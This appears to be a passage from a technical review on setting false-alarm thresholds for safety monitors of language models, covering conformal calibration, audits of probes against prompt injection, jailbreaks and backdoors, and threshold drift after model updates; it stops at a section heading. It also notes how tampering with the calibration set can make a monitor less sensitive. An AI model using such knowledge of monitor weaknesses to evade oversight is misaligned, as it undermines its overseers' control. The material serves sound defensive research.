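In *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, Min, Pham and Sun (2026) fitted an anomaly score to only 200 normal prompts and set a threshold for it. Activations in Llama 3 8B, one of their four models, have 4,096 dimensions. At the last token of the prompt, they measured how much the activation changed from each layer to the next. They compared this change with its normal mean and spread in every coordinate, which gave one diagonal Mahalanobis score per layer. They then used a shrunk covariance matrix to combine the 28 to 48 layer scores into a single number. They set the threshold at the 90th percentile of the leave-one-out calibration scores, for a target false-alarm rate of 10%.

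The false-alarm rates were above 10% in all three kinds of test:

- 12.5% to 15.7% with backdoors, which are hidden triggers that an attacker plants during training
- 13% to 22% with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training
- 13% to 19% with prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that the model has to process

At these thresholds, the monitor let through fewer than 1% of backdoor triggers on two of the four models.

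Min and colleagues attribute the excess over 10% to chance variation with 200 examples, but chance would push the true rate below 10% about as often as above it, and typically by only about two percentage points. A difference between the sources of calibration and test prompts can't fully explain the excess either, because the prompt-injection tests drew both from the same 100 prompts.

A likelier cause is that each calibration example was scored using statistics computed partly from that example. The leave-one-out step refits only the final matrix, while the means and spreads at each layer still come from all 200 examples. With 4,096 independent Gaussian coordinates, a new prompt's squared score at one layer would average about 83 more than a calibration prompt's, compared with a standard deviation of about 91. Real activations are correlated, so the gap is probably smaller relative to the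 spread of scores, but it would still raise the false-alarm rate. Leaving each example out of the means and variances too would improve the calibration and take very little computation.

### What counts as one case

The false-alarm rate also depends on the calibration unit, the independent case (such as a conversation or a task) for which the operator counts one alarm. A monitor may have ten chances to raise an alarm while an AI agent works on one task, and a false alarm at any of them can interrupt the task.

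If each check has a false-alarm rate of p and the checks are independent, the rate for n checks together is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 5%, this is 23% for five checks, 40% for ten and 64% for twenty.

Checks on the same task are usually dependent. Without assumptions about the dependence, Gao shows only that the combined rate is between p and np (or 100%, if np is larger). For ten checks at 5%, the combined rate could be anywhere from 5%, if they always raise false alarms together, to 50%, if no two ever do so on the same task. A more precise estimate of the rate per check would not narrow this range.

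Calibrating on each task's highest score avoids the problem. A task raises an alarm exactly when its highest score passes the threshold, so the operator can set the threshold by ranking these maxima, one per task, no matter how the checks within a task depend on one another. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) does this for agents whose tasks take an unpredictable number of steps. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) does it for an activation probe on models that control robots.

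The new tasks still have to be similar in length to the calibration tasks. If a threshold has a 5% false-alarm rate per task on calibration tasks with ten independent checks each, its rate rises to 23% on tasks with fifty independent checks.

The same reasoning shows why thousands of tokens don't count as thousands of independent samples. Suppose an operator has 50 normal conversations of 200 tokens each, and sets the threshold so that 100 of the 10,000 tokens score above it. If the tokens were independent, the operator could be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate per token is below about 1.2%. But the operator can infer almost nothing from this about the rate per conversation. The 100 high-scoring tokens could all be in one conversation, so that only one raises a false alarm, or there could be two in each conversation, so that all 50 do.

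Even the rate per token is less certain than it would be with 10,000 independent tokens, because exceedances of the threshold can be correlated within a conversation. If the correlation between any two tokens of the same conversation is ρ, the 10,000 tokens provide about as much information on the rate as 10,000/(1 + 199ρ) independent ones, which is about 480 for ρ = 0.1 and 50 for ρ = 1. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends a similar correction, clustered standard errors, for groups of related questions in language-model tests. For alarms per conversation, the sample size n is 50 regardless of ρ.

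Conformal methods for grouped data address a slightly different problem. *Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes "subsampling once", which draws one observation at random from each group and then applies the ordinary rank rule. If each group is a conversation, the resulting threshold is valid for one random token of a new conversation, but not for a monitor that checks every token. The method in *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023) requires the groups to be exchangeable with each other and the observations to be exchangeable within each group. Tokens generally violate the second condition because their activations depend on position. The first token, for example, often has a massive activation.

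### An audit of four monitors

Gao's audit applies the rule for maxima to four prediction tasks:

- **Models Under Pressure:** recognise high-stakes requests. A case is one request.
- **LASR:** predict whether Llama 3.2 3B will refuse a request, before it starts to answer. A case is again one request.
- **AgentDojo:** predict whether an agent built on Qwen2.5 7B will carry out malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. A case is one task with up to ten attempts.
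- **ST-WebAgentBench:** predict whether an agent that operates a web browser will fail at a task in customer-management software. A case is a task template, which can produce many runs.

The audit tests the calibration step, which uses only normal cases and is the same for probes and anomaly scores. It doesn't test anomaly scores fitted to normal data alone, because its monitors are probes trained on labelled examples. For comparison, Gao also built monitors that read only the visible text and others that combine text with activations.

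Gao sets the thresholds by the binomial rule described earlier, with 95% confidence, and abstains if there are too few calibration cases. The calibration cases are independent of each other and of the training data, and each gets the score of its highest-scoring safe attempt. The monitor raises an alarm only if a new score is strictly above the threshold.

This last condition matters when scores can tie. If several calibration scores equal the threshold and the monitor also raises an alarm on equality, its false-alarm rate can exceed the bound. If it raises an alarm only when a score exceeds the threshold, ties can only lower that rate. Gao's original code raised alarms on equality too, but correcting it changed no decision because no test score equalled a threshold.

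The results for the main activation monitors were:

| Benchmark | Normal calibration cases | AUROC | False alarms, 5% target | Detection, 5% target | False alarms, 10% target | Detection, 10% target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models Under Pressure | 69 | 0.945 | 1.0% | 50.0% | 2.0% | 64.6% |
| LASR | 372 | 0.934 | 1.8% | 71.9% | 8.7% | 77.8% |
| AgentDojo | 100 | 0.803 | 0% | 5.3% | 18.7% | 52.6% |
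| ST-WebAgentBench | 23 | 0.874 | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |

Adding text features raised the AUROC on Models Under Pressure to 0.957 and the detection rates at the two targets to 64% and 74%. It made almost no difference on LASR. Gao had required a detection rate of at least 80% at both targets, and no monitor met this requirement.

Adding activations to text features still raised the monitor's detection rate at the 5% target, by 26 percentage points on Models Under Pressure and 11 points on LASR. But the text-only monitor on Models Under Pressure used only simple word features, so a stronger text model might close some of the 26-point gap.

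### Too few cases, overlapping tails and a mismatch

ST-WebAgentBench had only 23 normal templates for calibration, too few to certify a false-alarm rate below 12.2%. More runs of the same templates would not have helped, because they would not have added independent cases. The test set alone produced 2,237 activation readings, but these were not independent cases either. When there are too few cases, Gao's software, like that of Sadhuka and colleagues, sets an infinite threshold, so it never raises an alarm and its false-alarm rate is zero. Gao reports this as an abstention rather than a success.

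The main problem on LASR was that normal and positive scores overlapped. With 372 calibration cases, the certified thresholds weren't much stricter than they had to be. Using the plain 95th percentile of the calibration scores, without any safety margin, would have raised detection only from 72% to 75%. The plain 90th percentile reached 81%, but its actual false-alarm rate was 11.4%. Gao later moved more of the data into calibration, but this didn't solve the problem because only a better score could.

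Models Under Pressure probably had both problems. With 69 cases, the threshold for the 5% target had to be the highest calibration score, which gives an average false-alarm rate of 1.4%. When the observed false-alarm rate rose from 1% to 2%, detection rose from 50% to 65%, so a threshold with a true false-alarm rate close to 5% would probably catch considerably more. The 50% detection rate therefore depends as much on the number of calibration cases as on the probe.

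AgentDojo had enough calibration cases to set a threshold, but they didn't match the test cases. The threshold for the 10% target was the fifth-highest of 100 calibration scores, which should give a false-alarm rate of about 5% on average. The activation monitor raised false alarms on 14 of 75 test cases (18.7%), and the text and combined monitors each did so on 15 (20%). If the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution, the chance of 14 or more false alarms would be 0.17%, even allowing for an unlucky calibration set. Gao reports about 20 such rates in the audit, and the chance that any of them would be this extreme by luck is still under 4%. More calibration cases of the same kind would have made the threshold more precise without correcting the mismatch.

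A secondary AgentDojo monitor, which averaged activations over the whole request instead of using the last token, ranked single attempts well (AUROC 0.92) but caught few of the unsafe cases at the fixed thresholds. Of the 38 cases with an unsafe attempt, it caught none at the 5% setting and four at the 10% setting, with no false alarms at either. The threshold had to be near the top of the 100 calibration maxima, and hardly any unsafe attempt scored that high. In 31 of the 38 cases, other attempts at the same task were safe. The monitor uses activations from before the agent acts on the hidden instructions, so safe and unsafe attempts at one task may have looked much alike.

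The AgentDojo results also depend heavily on using ten attempts per case. When Gao recalibrated for one attempt, the text monitor caught 5 of 14 unsafe cases at the 5% target, compared with 2 of 38 for ten attempts. Gao then repeated this with each of the ten attempts. Only four of the ten calibration sets were large enough for a 5% threshold. All ten were large enough for a 10% threshold, but the text monitor's detection rate ranged from 5% to 94% depending on the attempt.

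At the 5% target, the text monitor's two false alarms both occurred on tasks that used the messaging program Slack, as did all the detections. The false-alarm rate was 2.7% overall and 14.3% on Slack tasks, though two false alarms are too few to estimate the Slack rate.

Choosing a probe by its AUROC can make the alarm worse. On LASR, Gao trained a probe to separate cases only at low false-alarm rates. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but at a 10% false-alarm target, detection rose from 78% to 81% and false alarms fell from 8.7% to 6.7%. This result was exploratory, as Gao had already seen the test data, and a similar attempt for the 5% target reduced detection from 72% to 57%.

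Gao acknowledges substantial limits to the audit. The tests on Models Under Pressure and LASR were retrospective, because earlier results on both benchmarks were already known. About a fifth of the LASR test requests also appear in its training data, though detection was almost the same without them. Gao fixed the procedure in advance for the other two settings, but both fell just short of the planned number of test cases, with 38 unsafe cases instead of 40 on AgentDojo and 28 normal templates instead of 29 on ST-WebAgentBench. Both used a single layer of one 7-billion-parameter model, and AgentDojo included only one kind of attack. Allowing ten attempts per task is a stress test, and an agent that tries once would need its own calibration. The four settings are not a random sample, so they can't show how often activation monitors fail in general.

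### Monitoring text as a model writes it

*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compares a threshold that controls false alarms on average with one that controls them with high confidence. Its main monitors score text, not activations. A separate verifier model reads the output as it grows and, after each step, estimates the probability that it is correct or harmless. The monitor raises an alarm the first time this probability falls below a threshold, so the anomaly score is one minus the probability, and the calibration unit is the whole output.

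They control the average false-alarm rate with another form of the marginal rank rule. For the stronger guarantee, they choose the most sensitive threshold at which an upper confidence bound on the false-alarm rate does not exceed the target.

They tested both rules on mathematics solutions from Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90% of the problems, and a Mistral 7B model, which solved 26%. They also used FineHarm, a dataset of harmful and harmless responses, and conversations in which people had tried to provoke harmful answers. Targets ranged from 5% to 50%.

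The average rule kept its average false-alarm rate within the target on all the datasets. The high-confidence rule also stayed within the target. On the mathematics problems, its confidence interval over ten runs was within the target too, but it detected fewer wrong solutions than the average rule. Schirmer and colleagues recommend the high-confidence rule when a single violation would be serious and there are enough calibration cases. They varied the target but not the size of the calibration set, so the experiments don't show how much detection falls with only tens of cases.

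They also tested two versions of E-valuator, which trains a classifier for each step to accumulate evidence that an output is going wrong. One version uses a theoretical threshold that would be valid if the classifiers were perfect, and its false-alarm rate on the Mistral solutions exceeded the 5% and 10% targets. The other version calibrates its threshold on each output's highest value, as described earlier, and stayed within both targets. The simple thresholds detected wrong solutions about as well and raised the alarm earlier, after about half of the steps.

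Sadhuka and colleagues had found a much larger advantage for E-valuator. On one question-answering dataset with a 40% target, it detected 78% of failures with 31% false alarms, while a calibrated threshold on the raw verifier scores detected 36% with 12% false alarms. The results may disagree because their verifier wrote its probabilities as text. Models tend to repeat a few round numbers when they do this, which could leave many scores tied at the threshold and make a strict rule very cautious.

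The quality of the score mattered more than the choice of rule. Detection was close to 100% on FineHarm, where the verifier had been trained for the task, but stayed below 80% on the provoked conversations, where it had not. Schirmer and colleagues also replaced the verifier's score with the lowest probability the model had assigned to any token in a step, which is available without running a verifier. Detection on the Mistral solutions then fell from over 90% to about 50% at a target of about 30%.

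*ConformalGuard* (2026) tested a stricter false-alarm target of 1% on language-model classifiers for tasks such as spotting phishing emails. When test cases came from the same distribution as the calibration data, the conformal thresholds stayed within the target. Thresholds from other methods missed it by an average of 1.2 percentage points. The worst threshold, for a classifier based on Claude, exceeded the target by 3 points, giving about four times the intended number of false alarms.

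## Tests of whether a threshold survives new traffic and model updates

A threshold is valid for one population of normal cases and one version of the model. If users start sending different prompts, or the developer fine-tunes the model, the scores of normal cases can shift while the threshold stays fixed. The limit on the false-alarm rate from the rank argument then no longer holds. The corrupted factory images and the mismatched AgentDojo tasks were small examples of such shifts. In larger tests on language models, new traffic raised a 5% false-alarm rate to as much as 30%, and one model update raised a 1% rate to 15% while the AUROC hardly changed.

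### From curated prompts to real users

Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested whether thresholds set on curated instruction data, which is clean and easy to obtain, hold for real users. They set thresholds for a 5% false-alarm rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, then applied them to 500 harmless prompts from ToxicChat and 500 from WildChat, two collections of prompts that people had sent to chatbots.

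The monitors were five jailbreak detectors, each run on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. MTK tracks how a prompt's nearest neighbours among 1,600 reference prompts change from layer to layer. GradSafe compares gradients, HiddenDetect checks activations for signs of refusal, and the fourth is a linear probe. The fifth, windowed perplexity, measures how improbable the text is and doesn't use activations.

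| Detector | False alarms on ToxicChat, range over four models | False alarms on ToxicChat, Llama 2 | False alarms on WildChat, Llama 2 | Attacks detected, Llama 2, Dolly threshold | Attacks detected, Llama 2, ToxicChat threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MTK | 11.6–27.2% | 23.6% | 20.0% | 96.5% | 57.0% |
| Linear probe | 12.4–19.8% | 19.8% | 23.2% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| GradSafe | 7.8–30.4% | 7.8% | 9.6% | 77.5% | 69.7% |
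| HiddenDetect | 2.6–9.8% | 7.8% | 10.0% | 62.0% | 48.8% |
| Windowed perplexity | 12.2–17.4% | 16.2% | 15.6% | 34.3% | 25.2% |

On each of the two real-user datasets, the false-alarm rate exceeded 5% for 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model. The exception on ToxicChat was HiddenDetect on Mistral, which also caught only 4% of attacks.

With 200 calibration prompts, chance alone could produce a false-alarm rate somewhat above 5%. Tehabsim and colleagues calculated that if the Dolly and ToxicChat prompts were exchangeable, the observed rate would exceed about 9% only one time in twenty. Sixteen of the 20 ToxicChat rates were higher. When they recalibrated MTK on ToxicChat subsets the same size as the Dolly set, its false-alarm rate fell. On held-out Dolly prompts, MTK's rate on Llama 2 was close to 5%, so the calibration step worked, but on a population that didn't represent ToxicChat.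 A larger Dolly sample would only have made the estimate of the 95th percentile of Dolly scores more precise.

Part of the gap for MTK and the linear probe probably arises because the developers built both scores using other Dolly prompts as examples of harmless text, which makes new Dolly prompts score as especially normal. This can't be the whole explanation, because windowed perplexity uses no reference prompts and its false-alarm rate also more than doubled. Mislabelled attacks among the WildChat prompts don't explain much, since removing prompts with obvious jailbreak wording made little difference.

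Thresholds transferred better between ToxicChat and WildChat than from Dolly to either, though still imperfectly. An operator without trusted examples of their own traffic is therefore probably better off calibrating on another service's real prompts than on curated ones.

Calibrating on about 1,000 ToxicChat prompts lowered MTK's false-alarm rate to between 3.2% and 5.4% on the four models, but MTK also caught far fewer attacks (last column). On Llama 2, it caught 11% of one family of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 5.4% and all of them at 7.6%. With the Dolly threshold, MTK would have seemed to detect this family reliably. At a target false-alarm rate of 1%, none of the four detectors that use the model's internals caught more than 42% of attacks on average, although the best average AUROC was 0.962.

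### What model updates do to the ranking

An update can change activations even when the prompts stay the same. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B and applied them unchanged to updated versions of those models. The probes were meant to detect harmful requests, high-stakes situations, private information, and requests that a model should refuse. Twelve kinds of update, six layers and five training samples per probe gave 2,520 tests.

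Quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower precision to save memory, lowered the AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of 840 tests. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the weights, lowered it by that much in 43% of tests. QLoRA, which applies LoRA to a quantized model, did so in 54%. Fine-tuning also pushed the AUROC below 0.70 in about one test in seven, while quantization never did.

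The damage depended heavily on what the probe was meant to detect. Across all updates, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of tests of probes for private information, but in only 8% of tests of probes for requests that should be refused. Duan suggests that private details are a narrow feature that fine-tuning can easily displace. Some of the updates also trained the models to rewrite text containing such details, which may have changed the features the probe relied on.

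The update usually moved the difference between the two classes away from the original probe's direction, w, without erasing that difference. When Duan trained new probes on the updated activations in 42 of the tests, the new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC.

Duan could therefore repair the old probes without labels. The repair, called realignment, runs the same prompts through the old and new models, fits a linear map from the new activations to the old ones, and applies the old probe to the mapped activations. In all 111 tests that needed repair, it met the lenient criterion of recovering at least half of the lost AUROC, and many repairs did much better. For private information, the best repaired probes had AUROCs of 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update.

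Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, tried to keep probes accurate after fine-tuning by describing each activation by its angles to a fixed set of reference examples, called anchors. On Qwen2.5-3B, fine-tuning lowered the AUROC of ordinary probes by 8 to 10 points, while probes with one global set of anchors lost less than 5. Local anchors also helped on that model but made results worse on the 7-billion-parameter model.

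### False-alarm rates after an update

Those measurements all concern ranking. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) instead set a threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate before each update and measured the rate afterwards. They tested linear probes that detect harmful prompts on 16 public updates of models with up to 9 billion parameters. They used two datasets for two of the updates, giving 18 cases. The thresholds came from 1,000 or 5,000 harmless prompts, so small samples were not the main problem.

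The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 cases and fell by more than half in one. The table shows some of the 18, with ratios averaged over 1,000 random splits of the harmless prompts into calibration and test sets.

| Update | False-alarm rate, after ÷ before | Detection before | Detection after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to instruct | 17.4 | 40% | 79% | 0.917 | 0.911 |
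| Gemma 2 9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 41% | 68% | 0.920 | 0.921 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2 | 42% | 57% | 0.916 | 0.916 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, base to instruct | 1.6 | 37% | 43% | 0.909 | 0.913 |
| OLMo 2 7B, last training step | 1.06 | 83% | 84% | 0.986 | 0.986 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 74% | 37% | 0.978 | 0.973 |

In the first row, the average false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. On 250 safe prompts worded to sound dangerous, the share flagged by a probe at another layer of the same model rose from 5% to 48%. The monitor in the last row failed in the opposite way. It raised fewer alarms but missed nearly two thirds of harmful prompts, up from a quarter.

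Shire and Kim also ran a check based on Duan's criteria, which flags a case if its AUROC falls by at least 0.05 or drops below 0.70. It flagged none of the 18 cases, because the largest change in AUROC was 0.0058.

An update can change the false-alarm rate substantially without changing the AUROC, because the AUROC depends only on how the scores are ranked. Suppose harmless and harmful scores are Gaussian with means of 0 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. The AUROC is 0.92, and a threshold of 2.33 gives a 1% false-alarm rate and catches 37% of harmful prompts. If an update adds 1.3 to every score and the threshold stays the same, the AUROC is still 0.92, but the false-alarm rate rises to 15% and the detection rate to about 83%. This is close to what happened with Mistral 7B.

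### Predicting the change from two numbers

Updates can also change the spread of the scores. Shire and Kim therefore describe the harmless scores by their mean and standard deviation, μ₀ and σ₀ before the update and μ₁ and σ₁ after it. They assume that the update shifts and stretches the distribution but keeps its shape. The share of new scores above the threshold T is then the share of old scores above

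T′ = μ₀ + (T − μ₁) · σ₀/σ₁.

In the Gaussian example, suppose the update raises the mean of the harmless scores by 0.8 and their standard deviation by 20%. T′ is then 1.27, and the predicted false-alarm rate is 10%. The increase in the mean alone would give 6%.

Shire and Kim registered their predictions for nine updates before computing any test scores. Their two-number prediction of the change in the false-alarm rate was within a factor of 1.5 of the real change in 90.5% of the 63 combinations of update and layer, compared with 73% for a prediction that used only the mean. Many of these cases were easy because the rate barely changed. In the 22 cases where the rate changed by more than a factor of 1.5, the two-number prediction was within a factor of 1.5 of the real change 17 times, and the mean-only prediction was nine times.

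The method explains a change but doesn't forecast it, because μ₁ and σ₁ come from running harmless prompts through the updated model. Once an operator has run those prompts, they can count how many exceed the threshold. On 156 combinations of update and layer, counting how many stored calibration prompts exceeded the threshold caught 94% of the cases in which the false-alarm rate had doubled or halved, and correctly cleared 89% of the others. A check that put μ₁ and σ₁ into a Gaussian formula did about as well (92% and 90%), but the AUROC check caught only 2% of the cases in which the rate had doubled or halved.

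It is harder to say which updates are dangerous. Eight of the ten large increases came from a group of nine cases that mostly compared a base model with its instruction-tuned version. The models in that group also received the prompts as raw text, while the instruct models in the other group received them in their usual chat format, so the kind of update may not be the cause. The results also depended on which tokens the probe used. For the update from Llama 3 Instruct to Llama 3.1 Instruct, the false-alarm rate more than doubled when the probe averaged over the user's message, but at least halved when it used only the last position.

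In a more controlled experiment, Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral 7B themselves. After 25 training steps, the false-alarm rate at the worst layer was 1.6 times the target with general instruction data and 21 times the target with a safety dataset. They suggest that safety training moves harmless prompts toward the probe's harmful side, but they trained only once on each dataset.

### Anomaly scores may be more fragile than probes

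These studies used trained probes, whose scores change only when activations move along the probe's direction w. An anomaly score fitted only to normal data could be affected much more, because a Mahalanobis score adds up movements in all directions.

Shire and Kim found that, at one layer, 25 steps of general fine-tuning moved the average harmless activation by 29 units, after dividing each coordinate by its normal spread. Almost none of that movement was along the probe's direction, but it would raise a diagonal Mahalanobis score by roughly 29², or about 840, on average. If the 4,096 coordinates were independent and Gaussian, the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate would be only about 210 above the average score, so nearly every normal prompt would raise an alarm. Real coordinates are correlated, which makes normal scores vary more and the effect smaller, and none of these studies tested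 it. Still, an update that leaves a probe usable may require the developer to refit an anomaly score completely.

### Anomalies hidden in the calibration set

A calibration set can also be wrong from the start, if some of its supposedly normal cases are undetected anomalies. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, worked out the effect. Suppose the set contains n₀ normal cases and n₁ hidden anomalies, and let π be the expected share of those anomalies that score above the threshold. For a target of α, their bound is

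false-alarm rate ≤ α − (n₁/(n₀ + 1)) · (π − α).

If the score works, hidden anomalies are more likely than normal cases to exceed the threshold, so π is larger than α and the false-alarm rate falls below the target. For example, a calibration set might contain 300 cases, three of which are anomalies that outscore all the normal ones. The threshold for a 1% target is the third-largest score, which belongs to an anomaly. Two of the three anomalies score above it, so π is 2/3 and the bound is 0.34%. The operator gets fewer false alarms than planned, but the monitor misses every anomaly that scores below all three.

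If the hidden anomalies instead score lower than normal cases, they take up places in the ranking without adding high scores, and the threshold is too low. This can happen in practice, since Müller and Hein found that activations with small norms tend to get low Mahalanobis scores. But even if π is zero, the bound limits the false-alarm rate to α(n + 1)/(n₀ + 1), where n is the total number of calibration cases. With 30 anomalies among 300 cases, a 1% target rises to at most about 1.1%.

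The main risk of a contaminated calibration set is therefore missed anomalies. Bashari and colleagues measured this effect on six image datasets, using features from a pretrained network and a target false-alarm rate of 1%. They contaminated the fitting set and the calibration set to the same degree.

| Share of hidden anomalies | False-alarm rate, contaminated set | False-alarm rate after removing the top scores unchecked | False-alarm rate after checking the top 50 | Gain in detection from checking the top 50 |
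|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.8% | 1.7% | 1.0% | 17% |
| 3% | 0.5% | 2.7% | 1.0% | 52% |
| 5% | 0.4% | 3.6% | 0.8% | 79% |

Deleting the most suspicious cases without labeling them makes the threshold too low, as the third column shows, because some of them are normal cases with high scores. Bashari and colleagues instead labeled the 50 highest-scoring cases and removed only the confirmed anomalies. The gains in the last column are relative to the detection rate with the contaminated set. Labeling 50 randomly chosen cases and calibrating only on the normal ones gave a monitor that never raised an alarm at the 1% target, because 50 cases are too few.

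The theorem for this method adds at most 1/(n₀ + 1) to the target if no more than α(n + 1) cases are checked. With 300 cases and a 1% target, that means reading the top three conversations, which takes little time, and accepting a bound of about 1.3%.

### Re-scoring stored prompts after an update

The simplest fix after a model update is to run the stored calibration prompts through the new model and set the threshold again by rank. When Shire and Kim did this with 1,000 harmless prompts, the average false-alarm rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times the target in all nine cases they tried. It took one pass through the model and no new labels. The operator needs to have saved the prompts themselves, not just their old scores.

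If the stored prompts still represent normal traffic, the rank argument still applies to their scores under the new model, with the same minimum sample sizes. For an anomaly score, the developer should also run the fitting examples through the new model and re-estimate the mean and covariance before recalibrating.

A developer can reuse the same prompts for many updates, as long as they don't train the model on them. Otherwise the model may treat them differently from new prompts. Developers can train on these prompts by accident. Shire and Kim found 763 of their test and calibration prompts inside the conversations of a public safety dataset they had used for fine-tuning.

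Re-scoring restores the false-alarm rate, but not necessarily the detection rate. After the update of Mistral 7B, the detector caught 79% of harmful prompts at the old threshold, with a 15% false-alarm rate. At the new threshold it caught 35%, compared with 40% before the update. An operator who has examples of known anomalies should re-score those too, because the detection rate can't be measured on harmless prompts.

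Two apparent shortcuts work less well:

- **Realignment:** Duan's repair restores the ranking, but the threshold can still be in the wrong place. With one common way of fitting the map, Shire and Kim found the false-alarm rate off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases they tested. A second way failed in 13 of 27.
- **Live traffic:** An operator can keep the threshold at the same rank among recent unlabelled prompts. But if the share of harmful prompts rises from 1% to 5%, these prompts fill the top ranks and push the threshold up. In Shire and Kim's tests, detection then fell to between 21% and 32%.

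Re-scoring old prompts also can't correct for new traffic. Shire and Kim cite a concurrent study in which resetting thresholds on harmless prompts from a different population left the false-alarm rate off target. The stored set also needs protection from tampering. When the target false-alarm rate is low, the threshold depends on a few of the highest scores, so anyone who can add cases to the set can make the monitor much less sensitive.

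### Separate calibration for each source

If normal traffic comes from several known sources, such as chat, code and translation, the overall false-alarm rate changes whenever the mix does. Calibrating each source separately avoids this. Vovk's version, described earlier, requires the operator to know which category a new case belongs to, but *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses a rule that doesn't require this knowledge.

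The method reduces the activations to at most 32 principal components and fits a separate mean and shrunk covariance for each source. Each source k also has its own calibration set, so a new case x gets one conformal p-value, pₖ(x), per source. For a single case, the method raises an alarm only if every pₖ(x) is at most α. If x is a normal case from source j, an alarm requires pⱼ(x) ≤ α, which has probability at most α. This bound on false alarms therefore holds for each source and for any mix of them, even if the share of code suddenly doubles.

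As with Vovk's version, this requires more calibration data, because each source needs its own minimum number of cases. For a marginal guarantee of 1%, six sources need 594 cases instead of 99.

The rule also makes anomalies harder to detect, since a case has to look unusual for every source. Qian and colleagues studied this with attack prompts instead of normal traffic. Their known sources were methods of writing jailbreaks, and the task was to detect when a stream of attacks switched to an unknown method. They combined the p-values of the last ten prompts and required three alarms in a row. The monitor raised no alarms on 1,835 streams from a single known method, and caught 46% of switches to an unknown one. Across eleven methods, the detection rate correlated at 0.98 with how clearly the new method differed from the most similar known one.

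Calibrating the threshold separately for each source only helps with sources the operator already knows. All of the detectors still flag a harmless new use of the model as an anomaly.

### Weighting the calibration cases

The last remedy is the weighting mentioned earlier, which favours calibration cases that resemble the new traffic. The correct weight for a case x is the likelihood ratio,

w(x) = q(x)/p(x),

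where p(x) is how common such cases were when the operator collected the calibration set and q(x) is how common they are among normal cases now. The weighted conformal p-value replaces counts with sums of weights:

p-value = (w(x) + sum of wᵢ over calibration scores ≥ s(x)) / (w(x) + sum of all wᵢ).

With the true weights, this restores the marginal guarantee if only the mix of inputs has changed and the model still gives each input the same score as before.

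Weighting makes the calibration set effectively smaller. The usual measure is Kish's effective sample size,

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

Equal weights give n_eff = n. Suppose an operator has 200 calibration conversations, 20 of them about code, and a new customer uses the model only for code. Code makes up 10% of the calibration data and 100% of the new traffic, so each code conversation gets a weight of 10 and the others get zero. The weights add up to 200 and their squares to 2,000, so n_eff is 200²/2,000 = 20, the number of calibration conversations about code.

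The smallest possible p-value for a new code conversation is 10/210, or 4.8%, the same as with 20 unweighted cases. A rule with a 1% target would therefore never raise an alarm. If only half of the new traffic were code, the weights would be 5 for code and 0.56 for everything else, and n_eff would be 72.

A randomised p-value can fall below this floor, but only by chance. In the all-code example, a conversation that scores above every calibration case gets a p-value drawn at random between 0 and 4.8%, so the 1% rule flags it only 21% of the time, however extreme its score. In March 2026, Hennhöfer and Preisach proposed a smoothed p-value that avoids both the floor and the randomness. They replace each calibration score with a small bell curve, scaled by the score's weight, and use the area under the combined curve to the right of the new score as the p-value.

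The methods were compared on nine tabular datasets, with at most 10% of reports allowed to be false. The table shows average detection rates on four of the datasets.

| Dataset | Calibration cases | Ordinary p-values | Weighted | Weighted and randomised | Weighted and smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WBC | 106 | 0% | 0% | 10% | 42% |
| WDBC | 178 | 28% | 0% | 9% | 35% |
| Cardio | 827 | 4% | 2% | 3% | 9% |
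| Satellite | 2,199 | 26% | 25% | 26% | 28% |

Smoothing helped most with the smallest calibration sets and made little difference with 2,199 cases. It has no finite-sample guarantee, but the average share of false reports stayed at or below 10% on eight datasets and reached 11.2% on Satellite. In the far tail, the smoothed p-value depends on the width and shape of the bell curves rather than on data, much as a Pareto threshold depends on its assumed shape.

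The experiment also shows the drawbacks of weighting more clearly than its benefits. Hennhöfer and Preisach split each dataset at random, so there was no real shift between the calibration and test cases for weighting to correct, apart from the anomalies added to the test set. On WDBC, weighting reduced detection from 28% to zero.

The operator also has to estimate the weights. The usual method trains a classifier to tell calibration cases from new ones and converts its probabilities into likelihood ratios. With 200 cases and 4,096 dimensions, a classifier can often separate the two groups perfectly by chance, which makes the estimated weights meaningless. Weights based on a few broad categories, as in the code example, are much easier to estimate, but they are correct only if the distribution of scores within each category has stayed the same. If the calibration set contains no code at all,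 reweighting cannot help, and the operator has to collect trusted examples of code.

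## How teams building monitors for real use set their thresholds

Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI have each run activation monitors on traffic from their products or built monitors into them. Their reports explain how they chose some thresholds, and one gives the share of live traffic that a monitor flagged. None gives a false-alarm rate measured on production cases known to be normal.

Nearly all of these monitors are trained probes rather than detectors fitted only to normal data. Setting a threshold on the final score is the same problem for both, so most of what these teams have learned also applies to anomaly detectors. The exceptions are methods that need labelled attacks, which the developer of an anomaly detector may not have.

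### Weighing errors instead of fixing a rate

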